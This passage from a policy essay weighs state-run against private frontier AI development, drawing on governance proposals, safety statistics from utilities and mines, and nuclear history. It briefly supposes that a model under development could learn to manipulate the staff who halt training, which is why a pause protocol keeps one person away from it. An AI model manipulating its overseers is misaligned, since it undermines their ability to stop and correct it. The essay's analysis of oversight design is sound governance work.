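Each veto has a weakness. Bostrom acknowledges that when there are several companies, a competitor may offer whatever one company refuses to build. A government can also put pressure on a company that refuses, for instance through the Defense Production Act. The government's veto depends on officials understanding a fast-moving technology. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow and suggests regular meetings with an expert task force, officials placed inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. These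 measures would keep the government better informed, but working so closely with the developer could make overseers less independent.

Some of the protections for investors could interfere with a pause. Bostrom suggests placing data centres and copies of model weights abroad, so that the host government could not seize everything. This would also make it harder for that government to enforce a shutdown. As another defence against expropriation, he describes remote switches that foreign governments could operate together. For instance, nine countries might each send a coded signal to the data centres, which would keep running only while at least four signals arrived. Any six countries could then stop the machines by withholding their signals. The participating countries could in principle agree to use the switches for safety as well.

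Shareholders would have mixed incentives. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will resist confiscation, but they might also resist an expensive safety delay. His best reply is that AGI would affect shareholders far beyond their dividends, so they may care about more than profit. A stock market listing would help with transparency, because listed companies have to disclose more and face whistleblower rules. Bostrom counts these requirements among the reasons AI companies have stayed private, and mentions listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as a way to minimize disclosure, which would remove much of the transparency benefit to the public.

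Open investment would also give more people some influence. Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's population who live outside the United States. A small shareholder in a large company, however, has little power to demand a safety test.

### A partnership between the United States and its allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions, two of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fourth is a public-private partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the costs and receive different levels of access in return. He ranks this partnership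 against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best position:

| Property | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it deploys nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
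| Not prone to misuse by those in control | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied partnership ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. The national and private projects are more relevant to the choice between state-directed and market-led development, and neither wins overall. The national project ranks above the private one on legitimacy, security and safety, but below it on the other four properties. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They do not show how large the gaps are or how much each property should count.

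Belfield argues that the partnership would support safety because several governments would share decisions and their combined lead would reduce the pressure to hurry. Allies might also be able to back up their objections, since the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are key to the supply of advanced chips, and their governments could in theory withhold that supply. But Belfield doubts that this threat would be fully credible, because East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China. He also expects the partnership to look less threatening to adversaries than a national project would. Forethought's concern about Chinese reactions still applies, though, since Beijing might see an alliance of its main competitors as a greater danger than the United States alone.

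The proposal assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive and keep requiring huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made that expense and concentration unnecessary.

### Seven safety features and who could adopt them

Hastings-Woodhouse based her proposed safeguards for a government project on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares the main topics but leaves room for follow-up questions. She describes the interviewees only as experts in AI safety and governance, and does not say how many she interviewed or what she asked them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the interviews how widely experts support any of the safeguards, and have to judge the proposals on their reasoning.

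She announces four high-level priorities but describes only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI systems that are more capable than humans, that is, to make them behave as intended. It should remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence is unfavorable. It should also plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds, including how to avoid provoking other countries.

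The table lists her seven features. The last column is an inference about private companies, which she does not assess systematically.

| Feature | Main elements | Could a private company adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Routine and emergency reports, and a process for resolving dissent | Yes, but stronger whistleblower protection needs legislation |
| Pause protocols | Emergency halts, and evidence of safety before each new stage | Yes, but competitors could use the delay to overtake it |
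| Board oversight | Technical experts with binding authority over major decisions | Partly, since a company could later weaken its own board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe | Yes, but without a government inspector's legal powers |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on foreign projects and plans for crises | Mostly no |
| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with international agreements | Partly, for example by helping to design secure chips |
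| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority and speed of AI systems that do AI research | Yes, under the same competitive pressure |

Several of these features have precedents in private companies. The pause protocol borrows from Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, an engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent risk contacts one designated colleague, who halts the training run. That colleague does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have an hour to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors, and longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. If nobody resolves the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume training. This design makes sabotage easier, but Hastings-Woodhouse considers that risk acceptable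 because only the initial halt is automatic.

The board is harder to copy. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons facilities, but Congress would give the AI board binding authority. A supermajority of the AI board would have to approve each model before and after its initial training, before internal use, and whenever the project gave the model access to more systems or data. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others.

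Government audit has another advantage that companies cannot easily reproduce. An inspector general can subpoena documents, and the Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year. The department must publish those reports within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. This would give a state project some transparency, though the exception could cover the facts about dangerous capabilities that outsiders most need.

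Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear benefit in centralization itself, which is that a single project could apply the same pause thresholds everywhere without a less cautious domestic competitor gaining from them. She notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if such a competitor was outpacing it. However, a private monopoly or several companies under one binding rule would have the same benefit. Congress could also give an expert board authority over private developers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors. Most of the features she describes therefore depend on legal powers and freedom from competition, which are both possible without state ownership.

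The government has a more distinctive role in assessing foreign rivals. Some Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the intelligence division strictly separate from the teams building AGI, so that the builders could not exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster. She concedes that developers cannot yet produce a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. The separation would then matter a great deal, because the project's leaders would have to decide how much foreign competition they could tolerate during the pause.

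## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators in other hazardous industries

No government AI project has a track record yet, but public and private organisations have run power plants, waterworks and mines for decades, and researchers can count their violations, accidents and deaths. Hart and colleagues' ownership model predicts that private operators will cut quality wherever a contract leaves them free to. Regulators also set rules in these industries, so the evidence reflects both ownership and oversight. Only one of the four main studies compares public with private owners. The others examine the effects of changes in market pressure, political ties or the level of government in charge.

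### Regulating another part of government

American clean-air and drinking-water laws apply to both public and private facilities, so *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well the two groups comply. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. The estimates control for a facility's size and past record, the income and poverty of the surrounding county, and differences between states and years.

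| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation during the year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| "High-priority" clean-air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
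| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

Some of these percentages describe small absolute differences. A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be a high-priority violator in a given year. The largest relative gap is in monitoring violations, which occur when a utility fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly, report problems quickly or inform its customers. Konisky and Teodoro consider these better evidence about management than health violations, since a dirty river can push a utility over a contaminant limit. Monitoring violations are also failures to gather or pass on information, and public utilities were more likely than private ones to commit them.

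Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to the incentives of managers and regulators. A public manager must persuade politicians to raise charges or budgets to buy new equipment, while a private utility can usually pass the cost on to customers. A public manager also has less to fear from breaking the rules. If the regulator fines a city waterworks, the public it is supposed to protect pays the fine, and it can hardly close the only local supplier. If the regulator does act, the agency may turn to powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of administrative and court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

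The data support the claim about compliance better than the claim about punishment, since only one of the three enforcement estimates is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking-water estimate still counts as evidence, partly because their data cover nearly every utility of the size they studied. But which violators a regulator punishes is partly random, even when the data include every violator, so a 3 percent difference could easily be due to chance.

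The compliance result lost statistical significance when Konisky and Teodoro added all other types of large air polluters to the sample, perhaps because those facilities differ so much from each other. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder work as providers of last resort, which county statistics capture only roughly. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read that study's detailed results as broadly consistent with their own. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

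The study cannot separate its two explanations, which imply different remedies. If public utilities break rules because they cannot raise money, subsidies would help and heavier fines would make the problem worse. If they break rules because nobody punishes them, the gap with private utilities should shrink once a regulator can penalize them effectively, for instance by disciplining the responsible managers.

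### Profit and the cost of a shutdown

As the United States deregulated its electricity markets around 2000, utilities sold about half of its commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors sold with changes at those the utilities kept, which removes any trend common to the whole industry.

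She found that safety improved after the sales. There were fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and workers were exposed to less radiation, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity, so the safety improvements did not come from running them less. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, confirmed the increase in output.

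Most of the sellers in Hausman's comparison were private companies, as were the buyers. Karney describes the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. The comparison therefore shows what happened when private owners gained a stronger profit motive under the same safety regulator. Although it is often taken as evidence for private ownership, it provides little evidence about how a government-owned reactor would have performed.

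Hausman suggests that the profit motive improved safety because reactors are cheap to run once built, so every day offline is expensive for an owner who sells at market prices. This incentive depends on how long the regulator keeps a faulty reactor closed. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and $1 million of extra maintenance would cut the chance of a serious fault by 10 percentage points. If a fault closes the reactor for 20 days, the maintenance saves an average of $2 million and the owner will pay for it. If the regulator is lenient and the reactor loses only two days, the maintenance saves an average of $200,000 and a profit-seeking owner will skip it. With a lenient regulator, Hausman's study might have found that the sales made reactors less safe.

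She writes more generally that the result might not hold with weaker safety regulation. It might also not hold at a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has little future profit to protect. In any case, the law limits owners' liability for a catastrophe, so their private incentive to prevent one is too weak.

A later replication casts doubt on whether safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors of data and method in research on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and statistically insignificant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The replication covers only one of Hausman's four safety measures, though it is the one most central to reactor safety. The safest reading is that researchers have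 found no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and only fragile evidence that they made them safer. Neither paper could measure the risk of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

Counts of safety events also depend on what operators choose to report. Since 2006, each French department with a nuclear station has had to subsidize a local commission that monitors the station and informs residents. Bizet (2017) found that this monitoring made the operator comply better with reporting guidelines but did not change how much care it took over safety. The operator, EDF, is state-controlled, so public scrutiny can improve reporting by a public operator. But a researcher who only counted reported events might have mistaken the better reporting for a decline in safety.

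### Companies with friends in government

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied how Chinese companies' ties to the officials who supervise them relate to workplace deaths. Their sample of publicly traded companies in mining, metals, chemicals and construction covers 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or central post of at least that rank.

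Companies whose executives had personal ties to government ("connected" companies) had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After Fisman and Wang adjusted for size, industry, province and other differences, the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high. (A 2013 draft put the ratio at five.) Individual companies also had higher death rates when they had a connected executive than when they did not. Connected companies tended to have more state ownership, but adjusting for it did not change the result. This suggests that the danger came from the personal ties and could arise at a company with no state ownership.

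The pattern of enforcement fits that explanation. Among companies that were connected in some years but not others, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6 percent of the unconnected years without a death and in none of the connected years without a death. This difference is based on few cases and could be due to chance. In years with a death, the rate was about 16 percent for both groups. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away before an accident but not afterwards. Investors apparently thought so too, because connected companies lost up to 9 percent of their share value, relative to others, in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

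Fisman and Wang use a small model to show why an official might leave a dangerous company alone. A company that skips safety spending has a probability *p* of a fatal accident in each of two periods. The chance of an accident over both periods is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*).

An accident would damage the official's career by an amount *D*, and auditing the company would burden him by an amount *a*. He will not audit if *a* is greater than *p*(2 − *p*)*D*, even if he is certain that the company is cutting corners. With *p* at 10 percent, the threshold is 0.19*D*. Executives of connected companies can make trouble for the auditor, which raises *a*, so these companies are the first to escape scrutiny.

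Raising *D* should therefore make connected companies safer. Some Chinese provinces raised it with "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed safety targets. In provinces that adopted these rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and 30 percent at others. Provinces did not adopt the rules at random, and deaths were falling everywhere, but a general decline would not explain why connected companies improved so much more. Pollution fines also became rarer at connected companies relative to others, and Fisman and Wang suspect that executives had begun to use their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

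The study's main weakness is that companies choose their executives. A company planning risky projects might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would then expect accidents at such companies and react less to them, but investors reacted more. Politically connected companies might also be better at hiding deaths, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

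### Moving the supervisor closer to the mine

In March 1998, China's central government handed its 94 key state coal mines to provincial governments, hoping to make them profitable. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision through a new national agency, while the provinces continued to manage the mines. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, used both reforms to test whether local control leads officials to collude with the mines they supervise. The state owned these mines throughout, so privatization cannot explain the results.

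An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, analyzes 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Provincial control was associated with an increase of a little over one death per million tons of coal, about half the average rate of 2.45. Every province changed at the same time, so other national changes during those years could explain the difference. The increase after 1998 is statistically clear, but the decrease after 2001 is smaller and could be due to chance.

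A comparison between provinces is more convincing. Jia and Nie looked at whether the vice-governor in charge of safety was born in the province, reasoning that local networks make collusion easier. Under provincial control, provinces with a native vice-governor had roughly four more deaths per million tons than the others, a difference larger than the average death rate for the period. A native vice-governor made no detectable difference before 1998, and the effect largely disappeared after 2001. The effect under provincial control was smaller but still clear when Jia and Nie excluded an extreme 1998 figure for one province. They found no clear effect on the number of accidents, but the accident records are incomplete.

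Provinces with native vice-governors had more mine deaths when the provinces supervised the mines, but not when Beijing did. This timing points to collusion rather than simply worse management of mine safety, though Jia and Nie never observe a bribe. Having one body both run and check the mines cannot fully explain the deaths either, because a central ministry did both before 1998 and fewer miners died than under the provinces. The deaths seem to have depended on how closely the supervisors were tied to local interests.

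Raw figures for Chinese mines favour state operators. In 2000, according to the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin (2001), key state mines had 1.9 deaths per million tonnes, mines owned by local governments had 4.4, and township and village mines had 17.1. These figures are not adjusted for size, geology or equipment, and township and village mines were not all private. State ownership cannot explain why the rate at local state mines was more than double that at key state mines. China Labour Bulletin also reports that many local officials had a financial interest in the mines they supervised, so a lack of independent oversight may account for some of the deaths at small mines.

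### What carries over to AI

Regulators would probably find a state AI project hard to punish, as they do other parts of government. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A project that officials considered vital to national security would be just as hard to close, and, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, it could ask politicians for an exemption. A high-priority project could probably afford its safety work, so lack of money would be less of a problem. A regulator could avoid some of the difficulty of punishment by withholding permission in advance, as Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would do, instead of imposing fines afterwards, but it would still need enough political support to refuse.

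Hausman's mechanism applies less readily to private AI developers. A malfunctioning reactor stops earning money, while a model that could help someone design a pathogen can keep serving customers normally. The restriction of Fable 5 in 2026 shows that the US government can make a safety problem expensive for a developer, but the mechanism would work only if developers expected such action whenever they released something dangerous. The reactors she studied were also finished plants whose owners gained by running them steadily, whereas AI developers are racing to build the next model.

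Political connections could also become a problem in AI, in both China and the United States. Kalash's proposed firewalls would separate a government's roles as shareholder and regulator, but they would not stop a private developer from hiring former officials whom the regulator is reluctant to offend. In China, the local governments that pay companies to file AI models have an interest in the industry's growth, much as the provinces had in coal. Jia and Nie's results suggest giving safety decisions to officials with fewer local ties. But a national government that regards AI as a strategic industry has its own interests, so moving supervision to the capital may not be enough.

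These statistical methods are hard to apply to AI. Konisky and Teodoro could count health violations because the law sets a limit for each contaminant, but experts have not agreed on a comparable limit for dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers could instead count procedural failures, such as late incident reports or missing test results, which would resemble the monitoring violations on which public utilities did worst. The French evidence is a reason for caution, since better reporting did not lead to greater care.

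Chinese promotion rules were tied to deaths that happened every year. In Fisman and Wang's model, if the chance of an accident in each period is 10 percent, an audit is worthwhile for an official only if an accident would do career damage of at least about five times the audit's cost. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the damage has to be about 500 times the cost. An official overseeing a developer whose models carry a small risk of catastrophe would therefore have little personal reason to challenge it, whether the developer is public or private. Governments could tie promotions to more frequent events, such as near misses or skipped tests, but officials may then manipulate the figures. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found signs that Chinese local governments manipulated reported deaths after Beijing set each province a "death ceiling".

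## Case histories of nuclear programmes that oversaw themselves

A secret government AI project would build a dangerous technology and decide for itself whether it was safe enough. Such organisations are too rare to compare statistically, but nuclear programmes have worked this way since the 1940s. Archives, memoirs and official inquiries record what happened when people inside these programmes noticed a danger.

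### Secrecy and safety in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, depended on compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, limited workers to the information they needed, and they could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, was a partial exception, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium for sharing technical problems. After Groves complained, they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed them.

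This policy created a serious hazard at the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the physicist Richard Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below*. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium, so a lethal chain reaction in solution might need only a hundredth as much. Nobody had told the plant's staff. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos to sort out their measurements, saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

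Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities of uranium and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless the staff there understood the danger. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Engineers at Oak Ridge then started making their own safety calculations and redesigning the plants.

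Feynman's memoir is comic and he is its hero, so the details may be embellished. If the outline is right, the project responded well once its leaders knew about the hazard, because a senior scientist could set conditions and an officer at the site could relax the secrecy. But they learned of the hazard only because a visitor happened to notice a tank. Meanwhile, two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, neither knowing that the other was also a spy.

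### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans, which could then spread around the world. Oppenheimer reported this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Further calculations soon convinced the physicists, including Teller, that such a reaction could not happen.

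A reaction can spread through the air only if fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The physicists deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. When some of them wrote up the argument in 1946, they nevertheless wanted more work on it because it was complicated and had little experimental support.

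The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the group for putting top scientists on the problem but criticizes how they checked the answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the reviewers wanted the bomb to work. A few people in one country decided a question that affected everyone. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed one team to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently, both of which are possible inside a secret project.

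He supports this criticism with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb had three times the predicted yield. The mistake shows that the same institution could get an important calculation badly wrong after studying it for longer, though it does not show that the ignition result was unreliable, since that calculation was pessimistic by design. Outside scrutiny of the ignition question eventually helped. A radiation physicist revived the worry in a magazine article in 1975, and although other physicists scorned him, the article seems to have prompted a 1979 study that ruled out ignition much more firmly.

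Separate wartime programmes also corrected each other's errors. According to Ord, the Americans overlooked the workable design for a uranium bomb for two years, until British scientists told them about it. The Americans in turn corrected a British mistake about graphite, but German scientists never discovered a similar mistake of their own. These errors slowed the programmes without endangering anyone, but a faulty safety calculation could go unnoticed in the same way. This supports Forethought's argument that experts at other developers can catch what a single project misses. However, the British and Americans were allies who chose to share secrets, which commercial or military rivals might not do.

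### Dissent and the decision to continue

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, concluded in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

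The work continued after Rotblat left. He recalls that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and others because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He was writing some four decades later, so his account of their motives may be imperfect. Still, the project had lost the purpose that led many of its scientists to join, and he describes no leader asking them whether to go on. The ban on discussing his reasons also kept him from learning how many others shared them. A rule like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, which requires a positive case for proceeding to each new stage, would at least have raised the question of whether to continue.

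Leo Szilard, the chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, tried to reach President Harry Truman. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17 and signed by 70 people, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition's route. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's subordinate Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to the secretary of war's office, where an assistant filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

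Compartmentalization limited the number of possible signers, because many workers did not know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating on the grounds that it implied that a usable weapon existed. Groves was also looking for ways to act against its author, Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser that day about a meeting with Szilard. Lists in the petition's archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, but the lists do not prove it.

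Truman might well have used the bombs even if he had read the petition. A panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had already rejected a proposal for a harmless demonstration. The petition concerned the use of a weapon rather than a technical fault, but an engineer with evidence of a fault would have had to report it through the same official channel, via an officer who wanted the project to proceed.

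### The commission that promoted and regulated

After the war, Congress placed the nuclear programme under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the law gave the AEC three roles: to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. The NRC's *Our History* describes how the AEC tried to keep reactors safe without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry's growth.

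During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the AEC was putting promotion ahead of regulation and that its rules were too weak. By 1974, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the two duties separated, according to the NRC's *History*. The AEC's treatment of unwelcome findings is stronger evidence for the critics' view than this political agreement, which does not show that any particular safety rule was too lax. In the mid-1960s, the AEC had government scientists update a 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident could do. They found that the consequences could be much worse than in the original study, partly because reactors had become larger. The AEC did not release the work until 1973.

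An experiment at Hanford, the plutonium complex in Washington State, shows how far the AEC could go where it was the only authority. In December 1949, the AEC and the Air Force deliberately released radioactive iodine to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it. For the experiment, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and did not filter the exhaust, according to Gizmodo. Since iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, this fuel contained about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days.

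The Hanford plant released between 7,000 and 12,000 curies, two to three times the intended amount, and contaminated vegetation as far south as Oregon. A Hanford scientist later said the staff had not wanted to go ahead with the test in that night's weather. If he was right, the people closest to the hazard objected but could not stop it.

The government kept the release secret until 1986. ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments, pieced the story together from documents declassified in stages. The experiment had a real intelligence purpose, which could justify some of the secrecy. But Mark Goodman, who studied the releases for the committee, found that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in declassification, meant to protect the AEC and its officials from legal liability. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) reported to the Senate that the long silence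 had increased public concern.

On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how, from January 1975, the NRC regulated commercial nuclear power and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. The new agency also took over the weapons plants, including Hanford. The reform therefore gave private reactors a separate regulator while the government continued to oversee its own most secret facilities. Congress could easily draw the same line in AI by creating an independent regulator for companies and exempting a military project.

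### The warning from Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. A similar malfunction had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox, a private manufacturer, had supplied both reactors.

In these reactors, a tank called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water under pressure so it does not boil. At Davis-Besse, a relief valve on the tank stuck open. The pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The gauge therefore showed a rising water level while the reactor was losing water. The operators trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the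 operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both investigated an earlier incident, but neither told the utilities what operators should do if it happened again. More than a year before the accident, a B&W engineer wrote that the same event at full power could have damaged the reactor's core. He wanted the company to tell its customers to leave the emergency cooling pumps running. The department that handled customer instructions worried that this might overfill the system, and it still had not received an answer to its question when the accident happened.

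An NRC official also recognised in January 1978 that operators could misread the gauge, but the agency did not alert the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority independently analysed the problem, and his work reached both B&W and the NRC, but neither alerted the utilities. At Three Mile Island, the valve stuck open while the reactor was near full power. The operators again trusted the gauge, cut back the pumps, and took more than two hours to close off the leak.

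The Kemeny Commission blamed the plant's owners and B&W for failing to gather, analyse or act on safety information, and found a similar problem in the NRC. The operating company later filed a $4 billion suit against the NRC for not telling it about Davis-Besse, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*. The NRC no longer had any duty to promote nuclear power, and its staff had the relevant facts. Its independence did not help the operators, because nobody had the job of issuing instructions to other plants after an incident at one of them.

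### The warnings before Chernobyl

In the Soviet Union, the state owned the design institutes, the power stations and the regulator. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and boil more water. The control rods, which operators lowered to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. Pressing the emergency shutdown button when the rods were almost fully raised could make the reactor more dangerous for several seconds, because the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there.

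Soviet engineers had seen signs of both problems in earlier incidents, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an international review known as INSAG-7. In 1975, an accident damaged fuel in an RBMK near Leningrad and exposed weaknesses in the design. The organisations that ran the stations exchanged so little information that the Chernobyl staff did not know the accident's nature or causes. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina station in Lithuania revealed the flaw in the control rods. The designers told the other RBMK stations that they intended to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but no restriction was imposed. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. At Chernobyl, the operators had raised nearly all the rods when they pressed the shutdown button.

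Some information about the control rods reached the stations, but the operators never learned that they could be putting the reactor into a state where the shutdown system would fail. INSAG-7 also found that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for electricity production.

Both countries had engineers who understood the danger well before the accident, but their warnings did not reach the control room. Information failed to get through both under the Soviet system, where the whole industry had one owner, and under the American one, which had a private manufacturer, private operators and a separate public regulator.

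The countries differed more in what happened afterwards. The Kemeny Commission published its criticism of companies and government within seven months. The official Soviet account of 1986 put most of the blame on the operators, and Western nuclear professionals endorsed its main points, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts. According to the IAEA, the international advisory group based its first report on that account and corrected the report only six years later, though it stood by its general conclusions. State ownership may have contributed to the delay, but so did the lack of a free press and opposition parties. The American government took 37 years to disclose the Hanford release, so it too could hide a failure when it owned the facility and the work was classified.

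### Inspection by other reactor owners

The Kemeny Commission urged the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to watch how a plant operates, and then grades it. Its staff also analyse incidents and send the lessons to every member, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

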